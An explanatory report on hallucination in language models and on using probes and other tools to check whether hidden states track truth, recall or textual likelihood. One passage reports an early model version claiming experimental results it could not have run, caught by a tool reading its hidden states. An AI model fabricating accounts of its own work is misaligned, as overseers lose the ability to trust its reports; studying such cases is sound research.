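# Measuring whether a language model's internal representations match the facts and purposes they are meant to capture, and what this shows about hallucination

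## What internal representations and hallucinations are

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and predicts what text comes next. Before it produces a word, it turns its input into long lists of numbers, called internal representations. Language models sometimes produce fluent but false answers, known as hallucinations. Researchers study internal representations partly because they may contain signs of an error that aren't visible in the answer. To look for these signs, researchers compare the representations with what they should track, such as the truth of a statement or a fact that the developers taught the model.

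### From a question to an answer

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer given the question "Where was Joseph Conrad born?" first splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. "Conrad" might be one token, while the answer, "Berdychiv" (a town in what is now Ukraine), might be three or four. The model doesn't receive the letters themselves, which can make questions about spelling harder. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. Over ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The right answer is 1, and part of the difficulty is that a model may receive the word in pieces such as D/EEP/SEE/K.

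The model then turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers, often several thousand of them. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer slightly changes the vector at each token, first by mixing in information from the vectors at earlier tokens, then by a further calculation on that vector alone. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, or activation. A model with 80 layers produces 800 hidden states for a ten-token question. In the first layers, the hidden state at "Conrad" reflects little beyond the token itself. In later layers, it may carry the information that this Conrad is a novelist from a Polish family, and the hidden state at the final question mark may carry information about a town.

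That town's name isn't in the question, so the model has to supply it from its weights, the numbers that are set during training and stay the same from one question to the next. Parametric knowledge is what a model can recall from its weights without finding it in the prompt.

After the last layer, the model uses the hidden state at the last token to give every token in its vocabulary a probability, which produces the next-token distribution. It might put 60% on the first piece of "Berdychiv" and 25% on "Kraków". The software then picks a token (the most likely one, or a random draw weighted by the probabilities), adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete.

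Because of the random draw, the same model can be right on one attempt and wrong on the next, or give a different wrong answer each time. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, to be given only if known, and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in autumn, so all three answers were wrong. A model that assigns a small probability to each of many dates would be likely to give answers like these.

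### What counts as a hallucination

In this report, a hallucination is a fluent answer that is false or that the source given to the model doesn't support. An answer can have one of these faults without the other. Suppose a user pastes in a biographical note that wrongly gives Conrad's birthplace as Kraków, and asks the model to use the note to say where he was born. "Berdychiv" would be true but unsupported, and "Kraków" would be supported but false, so a grader has to decide which standard applies before marking either answer.

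Published definitions of hallucination differ. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) counts only cases where a model "confidently generates an answer that isn't true". Kalai and colleagues distinguish intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the user's prompt, from extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or the outside world. The letter count above is one of their intrinsic cases, since the question contained the word.

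Some theorists define hallucination without reference to truth. *Innovation* (2026) adopts a framework from earlier work by Kalai and Vempala in which a fact is any statement that the source of the training documents could contain. If that source is Wikipedia, a true statement absent from Wikipedia counts as a hallucination. This definition makes the mathematics tractable, but it is very different from what a user means by "hallucination".

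Testers tend to test for the two kinds of hallucination separately. In the system card for an earlier Claude model (the testing report published with a new model), Anthropic lists factual hallucinations and input hallucinations as separate tests. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis runs a legal benchmark that checks each piece of work against the documents supplied for the task. Work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other criterion.

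### Why models hallucinate

The account that Kalai and colleagues give has two halves, one about how models learn from text and one about how people grade them.

The first half concerns base models, which have been through pretraining (learning to imitate a large body of text) and nothing more. Imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements from the training data and half are errors picked at random, and the task is to label each one valid or not. Any language model can take this test. Let it label a statement valid whenever it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

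err ≥ 2 × err_IIV − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the chance that the model generates an error, err_IIV is the share of test items it mislabels ("IIV" stands for "Is It Valid"), and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the probability that the model places on statements above the cutoff and the probability that the training distribution places on them.

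In the proof, each error that the model mislabels as valid has a probability above 1/|E|, so a model that mislabels a tenth of all errors must generate errors at least a tenth of the time. Valid statements that the model mislabels have probabilities below this cutoff. A calibrated model places as much total probability below the cutoff as the training distribution does. The valid statements there can have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|, so the rest falls on errors. The bound has a factor of two because valid statements and errors each make up half the test.

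This matters for birthdays, which have 364 wrong dates for every right one, so |V|/|E| is tiny. No pattern connects one stranger's birthday to another's, so a model can only learn the date from its training text. To estimate how much the model has missed, Kalai and colleagues use Alan Turing's idea that the share of observations in a sample that occur exactly once estimates the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, one should expect a base model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

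Birthplaces are a milder case because a Polish surname, for example, makes some towns more likely than others. A model can therefore guess better than chance where someone was born, even if that person rarely appears in its training data. It can also give a plausible but wrong town.

The theorem doesn't prove that hallucination is unavoidable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system never hallucinates if it answers a fixed list of questions from a database and outputs "I don't know" to everything else. The bound doesn't apply to such a system because it isn't calibrated to the distribution of ordinary text. Developers also train their models further after pretraining, often to reduce hallucinations, so something else must explain why hallucinations persist.

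Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination persists because of how benchmarks are graded. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right therefore has an expected score of 0.3 if it guesses and zero if it abstains, and guessing would still score higher on average with a 1% chance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded this way. They propose that each question state a confidence threshold t and that a wrong answer lose t/(1 − t) points. If t is 0.9, the penalty is nine points, and a model with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 if it answers, below the zero it would get for abstaining.

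This half of the account is an argument about incentives, which the survey of benchmarks supports but does not prove. The study did not include retraining a model under the new scoring to see whether the hallucinations go away. Still, the incentive is real and the arithmetic is hard to dispute.

### How often current models hallucinate

Some benchmarks now penalise guessing. At its launch, AA-Omniscience (Artificial Analysis, 2025), a test of factual recall, gave one point for a correct answer, deducted one for a wrong answer and gave zero for an abstention. In the terms above, this is a threshold of 0.5, so answering raises the model's expected score if it is more likely to be right than wrong.

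The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 version, divides the number of wrong answers by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%.

Carbon's 11% hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not get right, not among all its answers. Together with its net score of 54, the rate implies that out of 100 questions Carbon got roughly 59 right and 5 wrong, and declined or only partly answered the other 36. A model that attempted every question and got 95 right and 5 wrong would have a hallucination rate of 100%, though most people would rather use it than Carbon.

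Models with similar net scores can also differ in how often they answer incorrectly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a net score of 0.57 for Mythos 5.1 on the public part of AA-Omniscience, where the model had no web search and abstentions again counted as zero. Its predecessor, Mythos 5, scored about the same, but Mythos 5.1 abstained less often and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers.

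Some kinds of hallucination can also become rare quickly. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* describes a report in Nature on researchers who reran the original prompts for 50 documented traits of language models on 20 models released since mid-2024. The newest models almost never cited papers that don't exist. The analysis was not peer reviewed. Maxim Topaz, a medical AI researcher at Columbia University, cautioned that invented references in published papers have increased since 2023, probably because more people use language models, including older ones.

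### Three things "fidelity" can mean

This grading and the theory are both based only on the model's output text. Kalai and colleagues treat a model as a probability distribution over strings, so their proof would hold even for a model that wasn't a transformer. The proof gives a reason to expect false answers but doesn't describe the model's hidden states when one occurs. The researchers do cite earlier work in which activations helped predict whether an answer was accurate.

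Measuring a model's internals requires a specification, a statement of what an internal state or a whole network should track or compute. Fidelity is the degree to which the internal states match the specification. However, people use "fidelity" for three different comparisons, and a model's representation of Conrad's birthplace can pass one while failing another.

When we check whether a model's internal state matches the world, the specification is the fact itself. For example, if a model is asked where Joseph Conrad was born, its hidden states at the end of the question match the fact if they encode "Berdychiv". If they instead encode "Kraków", perhaps because Conrad's name and that city often occur together in the training text, the model will give a false answer when it outputs what they encode.

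An internal state can be checked against the network's design. Suppose engineers want a network to name the present-day country of a person's birth in two steps, by finding the town and then finding the country the town is in. For Conrad, some internal state should hold "Berdychiv" before the network answers "Ukraine". If the network instead reaches "Ukraine" by a shortcut from other details of his life, its answer is right but it hasn't followed the design. A network can also follow the design perfectly and give the wrong answer, as it would if the engineers' table of towns wrongly listed Kraków for Conrad.

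A model's answer might not match its hidden states. The hidden states might carry "Berdychiv" while the model answers "Kraków" because the user has insisted on Kraków. Anthropic reports a case of this general kind from a coding session. An early version of Mythos 5.1 had rewritten the computer opponent in a browser game and produced two strategies. It wrote that "in my runs v2 wins decisively", although it had no means of running code. Anthropic's researchers applied a verbaliser, a model trained to describe another model's hidden state in ordinary language, to the tokens of that passage, and the verbaliser described the passage as a fabricated summary of an experiment. The case is suggestive, but the description is itself text from a model and could be wrong. The case also came from a search through transcripts, most of which monitoring had already flagged as concerning, so it doesn't show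 how common such mismatches are.

### The tools and the usual score

These comparisons mostly use three tools. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that learns to use hidden states to predict a property, such as whether the statement the model has just read is true. An intervention is a change made to a hidden state to see how the output changes. For example, one might replace a state from the Conrad question with the matching state from a question about Chopin, and check whether the answer changes to Chopin's birthplace. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The hope is that each direction stands for something a person can recognise.

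Researchers usually report how well a probe or other detector catches hallucinations as its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the detector scores a random hallucination above a random correct answer, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For example, suppose a detector gives three hallucinations the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three correct answers the scores 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, where a higher score marks an answer as more likely to be a hallucination. There are nine ways to pair a hallucination with a correct answer, and the hallucination has the higher score in all but one (0.4 against 0.5). The AUROC is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89.

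An AUROC involves no cutoff, so it doesn't measure how many false alarms a user will get. Catching all three hallucinations here requires flagging every answer that scores 0.4 or more, including one of the three correct answers. If correct answers outnumbered hallucinations by twenty to one and scored in the same proportions, the AUROC would still be 0.89, but at this cutoff a user would get between six and seven false alarms for every hallucination caught.

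## Deciding what an internal state is supposed to represent

A hidden state is right or wrong only relative to what it is meant to represent. A state that encodes "Kraków" for Joseph Conrad is wrong if it is meant to represent his birthplace, but it may be right if it is meant to represent the Polish city that appears most often near his name. The first step in any measurement is therefore to specify what the state is meant to represent.

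### When a state represents a property

Machine-learning researchers often call any hidden state a representation, whatever it does. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) follows philosophers of cognitive science in reserving the word for a state that helps explain why a system succeeds or fails at a task. She sets three criteria for representation and gives a test for each.

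The first criterion is information. The hidden states have to carry information about the property, so a probe trained on some of them should be able to predict the property from others. In mathematical terms, the information that a hidden state h carries about a property Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z before seeing the hidden state and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's expected loss (its average penalty for putting low probability on the right label) can't be smaller than this remaining uncertainty. If half the statements in a test are true, H(Z) is one bit. A probe with an expected loss of 0.3 bits would then show that the hidden states carry at least 0.7 bits of information about truth.

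The second criterion is use, meaning that the later layers rely on this information to do the task. Harding's test changes a hidden state so that probes become less certain about the property, while probes for other properties give roughly the same predictions as before. The output should then get worse in a way that fits the property. For example, a model continuing "the man with the children" might give 99% to "is" and 1% to "are". If it relies on the subject being singular, removing that information should bring the two words closer to 50% each. A switch from "is" to "was" would also change the output, but it wouldn't be evidence that the model relies on whether the subject is singular or plural.

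The third criterion is misrepresentation, which means the hidden state must be able to represent the property incorrectly. Harding imagines that BERT, an early transformer, wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that a researcher suspects it represented "waltzes" as a verb. To check, the researcher shifts the hidden state towards "noun" without changing anything else. If BERT then assigns a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, the suspicion was right.

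Meeting only one of these criteria establishes very little. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image, who reaches left for an object on the right. This person's visual states carry just as much information about the object's location as anyone else's, so the amount of information can't explain the mistake. Use isn't enough either, since adding large random numbers to almost any hidden state will spoil the answer, whatever the state represents. The ability to misrepresent is also not enough, since a stopped clock can show the wrong time but carries no information about the time.

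Some philosophers leave out the third criterion. *Representation in large language models* (2025) does so on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. But whether or not Harding's test belongs in the definition, it is useful for research on hallucination, as it distinguishes answers that are wrong because the hidden state was wrong from those that are wrong for other reasons.

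### Four standards for a belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) consider the narrower case of a hidden state that works like a belief by marking a sentence as true or false. They propose four standards, which a state can meet to varying degrees.

A probe is accurate if its readings are mostly right on subjects where the model should have true beliefs. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes for accuracy and got high scores, but none of their statements contained a negation. Levinstein and Herrmann later added statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France". On a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, where guessing would get about 50%. A probe that had learned to spot familiar pairings, such as Paris with France, would fail in this way.

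Coherence means that the readings fit together. If a model gives 80% to "Paris is in France", it should give 20% to "Paris is not in France", and rewording either sentence shouldn't change its probability. Researchers can check this without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should still add up to one. Coherence doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a description of a different world, in which Conrad was born in Kraków, can be coherent too. Burns and colleagues built a probing method largely on coherence, and Herrmann and Levinstein think the method proved fragile because many properties other than belief are also coherent.

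Uniformity means that the same way of reading the hidden states works across subjects. For example, a direction found with statements about cities also works on statements about numbers. Without uniformity, we couldn't trust a probe on a question whose answer nobody knows. But uniformity alone doesn't show that a direction represents truth, because a direction that marked whether a sentence contained the word "not" might be just as uniform.

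The last standard, use, is close to Harding's criterion. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out in the rain. The model picks the umbrella. A researcher then pushes the hidden state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false". If the model switches to the newspaper, this is some evidence that it was using the state as a belief. Use alone doesn't make a state a belief, since a state that marks the prompt as French also strongly affects the answer. Use is also harder to test for beliefs than for grammar, because a truthful model and a deceptive one would both do better with more true beliefs but would give different answers.

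Even together, the standards can fail to determine what a state represents. Researchers need settled facts to test accuracy, and for such facts, being true coincides with many other properties, such as Herrmann and Levinstein's examples "believed by most Westerners" and "true and easily verifiable online". A state that tracked either property could look accurate, fairly coherent and uniform, and a model might well use it.

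### The disjunction problem

This is a case of the disjunction problem, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor described in 1987. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, explain it with a brain state that occurs whenever someone sees a dog, but also when they see a horse in poor light. If the state represents whatever causes it, then it represents the disjunction "dog, or horse in poor light", and we can't say, as we'd like to, that the person has mistaken a horse for a dog.

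One could excuse any hallucination in the same way. A hidden state that encodes "Kraków" for Conrad would be correct, because it would represent "his birthplace, or a city strongly linked with his name". More data on what the state correlates with wouldn't help, because the state correlates with both.

One way to decide what a state represents is to ask what it is for. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. Teleosemantic theories, associated with Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske, apply this idea to representation. They hold that a state represents dogs if animals have it because it helped their ancestors respond to dogs. If a horse triggered that state, the response would be a mistake, however often it happened.

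The classical version of the theory has trouble with anything that didn't evolve. In a thought experiment by Donald Davidson, lightning strikes a swamp and happens to produce an exact duplicate of a person. This "Swampman" behaves like the original but has no evolutionary history, so under the classical version his brain states would represent nothing. A language model has no evolutionary history either. Nicholas Shea's version of the theory (2018) allows functions to come from learning and design as well as from evolution. Swampman's states would start to represent things once he had learned from his successes and failures, and the same could be true of a trained network.

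A network's function should be easier to find than an animal's, because engineers write down what training improves. But they usually write down more than one quantity. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text, while later training often rewards it for answers that people rate highly. Harding avoids choosing between them by stipulating the task and defining what a state represents relative to it. This suggests that a specification should name the task as well as the property. For example, researchers can test the specification "this direction should mark true statements when the model is answering factual questions", whereas "this direction means truth" is too vague.

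Naming the task also guards against reading too much into a correlation. Huh and colleagues found that the hidden states of large models arrange the same inputs in increasingly similar ways, and have proposed that the models are converging on a shared picture of reality. Landau and Keren respond that similarity between two models doesn't establish what either represents. They also cite a mathematical result by Gröger and colleagues showing that larger models allow more accidental correlations between their activations and any given property. Many of the reported similarities disappeared once Gröger and colleagues corrected for this.

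### What a truth direction might track

A truth direction is a direction in the space of hidden states along which true and false statements separate. A direction found using simple statements about capitals and animals might track truth, what people widely believe, what is likely in text, or what the model recalls. To find out which, a researcher needs to test it on statements for which these four things differ.

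The table below gives six statements for an imagined model whose weights link Conrad to Kraków but not to Berdychiv. Ewa Mazur is an invented office clerk, born in Lublin, whom no one has written about. "Likely in text" means that ordinary writing would probably continue this way, and "recalled" means that the model's weights link the statement's subject directly to what is claimed about it. A "no" under "widely believed" includes cases where most people have no opinion.

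| Statement | True | Widely believed | Likely in text | Recalled by this model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The Great Wall of China is visible to the naked eye from the Moon. | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Joseph Conrad was born in Berdychiv. | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Joseph Conrad was born in Kraków. | No | No | No | Yes |
| Ewa Mazur was born in Warsaw. | No | No | Yes | No |
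| Bordeaux lies farther north than Toronto. | Yes | No | No | No |

The statement about Paris doesn't help distinguish the four candidates, because it has the same label under all of them. Many statements in an easily labelled dataset have this problem. The other five statements are more useful. If the direction tracks truth, the statements about Paris, Berdychiv and Bordeaux should score high and the rest low. If it tracks recall, those about Paris, the Great Wall and Kraków should score high. If it tracks likelihood in text, all except those about Kraków and Bordeaux should score high. If it tracks popular belief, only those about Paris and the Great Wall should score high.

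The researcher would want many statements of each kind, since a single score could be high or low for an unrelated reason. They would also have to fill in the last column separately for each model, for instance by asking it many times where Conrad was born. A low score for Bordeaux might mean only that the model doesn't know one of the two latitudes it needs to work out the answer, so the researcher should first check that it knows both.

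If the direction tracks recall, as some experiments on hallucination suggest hidden states often do, a hallucination detector built on it would catch "Warsaw" for Ewa Mazur but miss "Kraków" for Conrad. The high score for "Kraków" is correct if the direction is meant to mark recall, but an error if it is meant to mark truth because the task is to answer factual questions. In the second case, the researcher has found a kind of hallucination that the detector will keep missing.

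These scores show what information the direction carries. Testing whether the model uses that information requires an intervention. But Harding accepts that two properties may be so closely correlated in the training data that no intervention can separate them, and then there may be no fact about which one the state represents.

### The objection that transformers represent nothing

All of this assumes that a model's hidden states can represent facts. Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) deny this in *Incentives or Ontology?*, where they dispute the argument by Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI that hallucination persists because benchmarks reward guessing. Ackermann and Emanuilov write that transformers "do not represent the world; they model statistical associations among tokens". On this view, "Socrates" and "Athens" have similar vectors only because the words often occur together. Where the training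 text is sparse, the model fills the gap with whatever fits. A low probability reflects a lack of precedent in the text, not the model's recognition of its own ignorance. They conclude that better incentives can't teach a model when to abstain, because nothing inside it marks the difference between knowing and not knowing.

If they are right, a hallucination isn't a misrepresentation, and probing for a truth direction is a waste of time. As evidence, they cite their experiments with an external checker, the Licensing Oracle, which compares each claim with a structured store of facts and forces the model to abstain when the claim fails the check. They report that the Oracle prevented every false answer.

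The experiment doesn't support such a strong conclusion. A fact-checker who caught every one of a reporter's mistakes wouldn't have shown that the reporter had no beliefs. The theoretical argument also falls short, because knowing what training rewards isn't enough to know how the model works. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that evolution selected for reproduction, and humans came to track the truth in some areas because that helped them reproduce. Tracking facts could similarly help a model predict text.

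The objection is also hard to reconcile with how models abstain. On AA-Omniscience, for example, Gemini 4 Carbon left many questions unanswered or only partly answered, and got few wrong. Abstention may well be another learned pattern of text, as Ackermann and Emanuilov would say, but if a model abstains mainly on questions it would otherwise get wrong, something in its computation must distinguish those questions from the others.

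The best reply would be evidence that the model uses the information in its hidden states, since finding the information there isn't enough. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites Gurnee and Tegmark's finding that Llama-2's hidden states encode places and times, and warns that such a mapping doesn't show that the model represents them. But if researchers changed only the part of a hidden state that marks a statement as true, and the model then answered as if it took the statement to be false, it would be hard to maintain that the state represents nothing, at least in Harding's sense. The strength of this reply depends on how cleanly researchers can make such changes.

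A deeper version of the objection concerns whether a system trained only on words can refer to anything outside them. In 1990 Stevan Harnad compared the problem to learning Chinese from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where each unknown word leads only to more unknown words. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that some models escape this problem, particularly those trained further on human feedback, because this training gives them the right kind of connection to the world. According to *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), it is hard to find a function in pretraining alone that involves the world. If so, truth would be a safer specification for a model with further training than for a base model.

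Researchers can take measurements before settling this debate. Part of Ackermann and Emanuilov's view amounts to a prediction that hidden states should follow the "likely in text" column of the table, which could be true of one model and false of another.

### Hallucination as misrepresentation in the output

*From Hallucination to Reliability* (Rathkopf, 2026) defines hallucination as a kind of misrepresentation, and its definition does not rely on hidden states. On this account, an output is a hallucination if it misrepresents its subject under the standard way of interpreting outputs of that kind, it does so non-strategically (which rules out lies), and the fault lies in the model's own generation, not in its training data or the input.

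The standard interpretation matters because the same output can be an error in one setting and harmless in another. Rathkopf's example is a website of realistic cat pictures made by the image generator StyleGAN. We normally take a photograph to show a particular animal at a particular place and time, so the pictures misrepresent the world if we read them as photographs. A viewer who knows that StyleGAN made them can draw more limited conclusions. Similarly, "Joseph Conrad was born in Kraków" is a hallucination in a factual answer but not in a novel about an imaginary Conrad.

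Rathkopf argues that correctness should be judged against the subject itself, not the training data. Aithal and colleagues, who study image-generating models, count an output as a hallucination when it falls where the real data are very sparse. Rathkopf points out that some scientific discoveries would then be hallucinations, because a discovery may not resemble any existing data. His standard corresponds to the table's "true" column, not its "likely in text" column.

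His third condition makes his definition narrower than the one used here. If the training data or a user's note wrongly gave Kraków as Conrad's birthplace and the model repeated it, he would call the answer an error but not a hallucination. The distinction is reasonable but hard to apply to a model trained on a large share of the internet, because someone would have to find out where the error came from.

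Since Rathkopf's definition applies only to outputs, it would still work if Ackermann and Emanuilov were right about hidden states, but it can't be used to locate the error inside the model. The output "Kraków" misrepresents Conrad's birthplace whether the hidden states encoded Kraków, encoded Berdychiv, or encoded no particular town until the last few layers. Telling these cases apart requires reading the hidden states.

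## Reading truth from hidden states with a probe

To read a hidden state, researchers usually train a probe on it. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced probes in 2017 to find out what each layer of a neural network encodes. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a classifier to label statements as true or false from the hidden states of a model that had just processed them. Their probes did badly on negated statements in later tests, but much of the research on detecting hallucinations with probes still uses the same method.

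### Training and testing a probe

The researcher collects questions, often several thousand, with known answers, and labels each answer to be tested 1 if it is a hallucination and 0 if it is correct. A language model with fixed weights then processes each question and answer, and the researcher saves the hidden state at one token and one layer. This state is a vector h of perhaps 4,096 numbers.

The usual choice of token is the last one in the answer, because its hidden state can reflect the whole answer. Someone who wants a warning before the model answers would use the last token of the question instead. (Orgad and colleagues found the strongest signal at the tokens that state the answer itself, which a later section covers.)

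The best layer to probe varies between models, so researchers usually train a separate probe at each layer and compare them. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) does this for three models with 7 to 8 billion weights. On ordinary-language benchmarks, linear probes did best at layers 13 to 18 of 32 in Llama and Mistral, and at layer 19 or 20 of 28 in Qwen.

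The probe itself is usually a logistic regression. It estimates the probability p that an answer is a hallucination:

p = sigmoid(w · h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w · h multiplies each number in the hidden state by its own weight and adds the results, b is a constant, and the sigmoid turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. Training finds the w and b that minimise the average of −log(probability given to the right label). Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe measures how far each state lies along it.

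A probe with 4,096 weights trained on only a few thousand answers can fit coincidences in its training data. Researchers limit this with L2 regularisation, which adds a training penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. They also score the probe on answers it wasn't trained on. In five-fold cross-validation, for example, they split the answers into five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until they have tested on each part once.

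Reporting only the best of 29 layers can also inflate a probe's score, because some of that layer's lead will be luck. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, measured this effect by shuffling the labels, which left no real signal to find. The best layer still beat a classifier that used only the question's text by 0.6 percentage points on average, so a lead of about one point is not evidence of a real signal.

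### Written pairs and generated answers

The answers can come from two sources, and the choice of source greatly affects the results. A paired dataset has a true and a false answer to each question, and the researcher gives the model both. For Joseph Conrad's birthplace, the researcher would give the model "Berdychiv" in one run and "Kraków" in another, whatever it would have answered by itself. Alternatively, the researcher can let the model answer and then grade what it wrote.

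Paired data are convenient because nobody has to grade the answers and exactly half of them are false. Each question also appears once with each label, so its difficulty can't reveal the label. Probes do very well on paired data. Aiersilan used about 400 items from each of four datasets, most of them pairs, and linear probes reached AUROCs between 0.904 and 1.000. The lowest scores came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The highest came from simple statements on topics such as capitals and chemical symbols, in which the true and false versions differed by a single word.

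Aiersilan also tested self-consistency, a method that asks the model the same question several times and treats disagreement as a sign of hallucination. It never scored above 0.541. The method uses only the question, so it gives both answers in a pair the same score, apart from random variation. As Aiersilan acknowledges, the low score comes from how the test is set up and doesn't mean the method is bad at detecting a model's own mistakes.

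Linear probes are much less accurate on those mistakes, which are the ones users of a hallucination detector care about. Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, graded answers from three Qwen3 models (0.6, 8 and 32 billion weights) to trivia questions, school mathematics problems and medical exam questions. Linear probes had AUROCs from 0.514 to 0.821. On the trivia questions, they scored about 0.76 regardless of model size. Aiersilan used different models and datasets, so the source of the answers may not explain the whole gap.

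### How simple the signal is

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, looked at what a probe picks up when it does well on paired data. They used three models of about 7 billion weights (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B) and three datasets with between 4,135 and 20,000 examples. In each of the nine combinations they averaged the hidden states of the hallucinated answers to get μ₁, averaged those of the correct answers to get μ₀, and took the difference:

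δ = μ₁ − μ₀

This vector is the mean shift. An answer's score is the projection of its hidden state h onto δ, which is h · δ divided by the length of δ. The division doesn't affect the ranking, so the example below leaves it out.

Suppose hidden states had two numbers instead of about 4,000, and a researcher had three correct answers and three hallucinations:

| Answer | Hidden state | Score along δ = (2, 1) | Score along (2, −1) |
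|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | (1, 1) | 3 | 1 |
| Correct | (2, 3) | 7 | 1 |
| Correct | (3, 5) | 11 | 1 |
| Hallucinated | (3, 2) | 8 | 4 |
| Hallucinated | (4, 4) | 12 | 4 |
| Hallucinated | (5, 6) | 16 | 4 |

The correct answers average (2, 3) and the hallucinations average (4, 4), so δ is (2, 1). The first state's score is 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3, and the other scores are calculated the same way. Only one of the nine pairs is in the wrong order (8 against 11), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

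The mistake happens because both groups are spread along a slanted line, and some of that spread affects the score along δ. The direction (2, −1) is at right angles to the spread and separates the groups perfectly. A logistic regression with w = (2, −1) and b = −2.5 would give every correct answer a 0.18 probability of being a hallucination, and every hallucination a probability of 0.82.

Lee and colleagues' results have the same pattern. Averaged over the nine combinations, the projection onto δ had an AUROC of 0.834, and a regularised logistic regression on the whole hidden state had 0.952. If two groups have the same bell-shaped spread, the best direction for separating them is Σ⁻¹δ, where Σ is the covariance matrix that describes the spread. In 4,000 dimensions Σ has about eight million separate entries, too many to estimate well from a few thousand examples. With a standard correction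 for this problem, the AUROC rose to 0.920, which closed 73% of the gap between δ and the logistic regression. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from leaving out the spread rather than from a more complicated pattern.

They also removed δ by subtracting from every hidden state its component along that direction. A logistic regression on what was left had an AUROC of 0.499, and Lee and colleagues conclude that the mean shift is necessary for detection. This result is less informative than it looks, because it follows almost entirely from algebra. Once δ is gone, the two groups have the same mean. Consider a probe with w = 0, which gives every answer the same probability, equal to the share of hallucinations in the data. The slope of the training loss with respect to w at that point is

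−Σ(yᵢ − p)hᵢ = −n₁(μ₁ − μ)

where yᵢ is the label of answer i, n₁ is the number of hallucinations and μ is the mean of all the states. When the two groups have the same mean, μ₁ equals μ and the slope is zero. The loss has a single lowest point, so training can't improve on w = 0, and the probe ends up guessing. This would happen with any dataset. It doesn't mean that the remaining dimensions carry no information. If correct answers lay at −1 and 1 along one of them and hallucinations at −3 and 3, both groups would average zero, but the distance from zero would separate them perfectly.

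Lee and colleagues provide better evidence that a simple probe is enough. They trained a small neural network, which can draw curved boundaries, on the same hidden states, and its AUROC was within 0.002 of the logistic regression's in all nine combinations. They also built twelve more complex designs, such as ones that track how the hidden state changes from layer to layer, and none beat the logistic regression. Eleven had AUROCs from 0.680 to 0.890 on the same task. The twelfth has no comparable score because it aligns the hidden states of two datasets. Averaging the probes from five well-chosen layers did slightly better than a single probe, at 0.954.

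These results hold only for paired examples. In a small pilot, Lee and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the 817 TruthfulQA questions and graded the answers it generated, 370 of which were hallucinations. A probe on written pairs from TruthfulQA had an AUROC of 0.943 for this model. But when they projected the hidden states of the generated answers onto the δ from the written pairs, the AUROC was 0.477, no better than guessing. The mean shifts for the two sets of answers were almost at right angles.

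It isn't clear why. The probe detects more in the written pairs than how surprising the text is to the model. Lee and colleagues also tested perplexity, a standard measure of that surprise, and its AUROC on those pairs was only 0.533. Surprise would have been a possible explanation, because a probe that detected only surprise wouldn't help with errors that the model itself considers likely.

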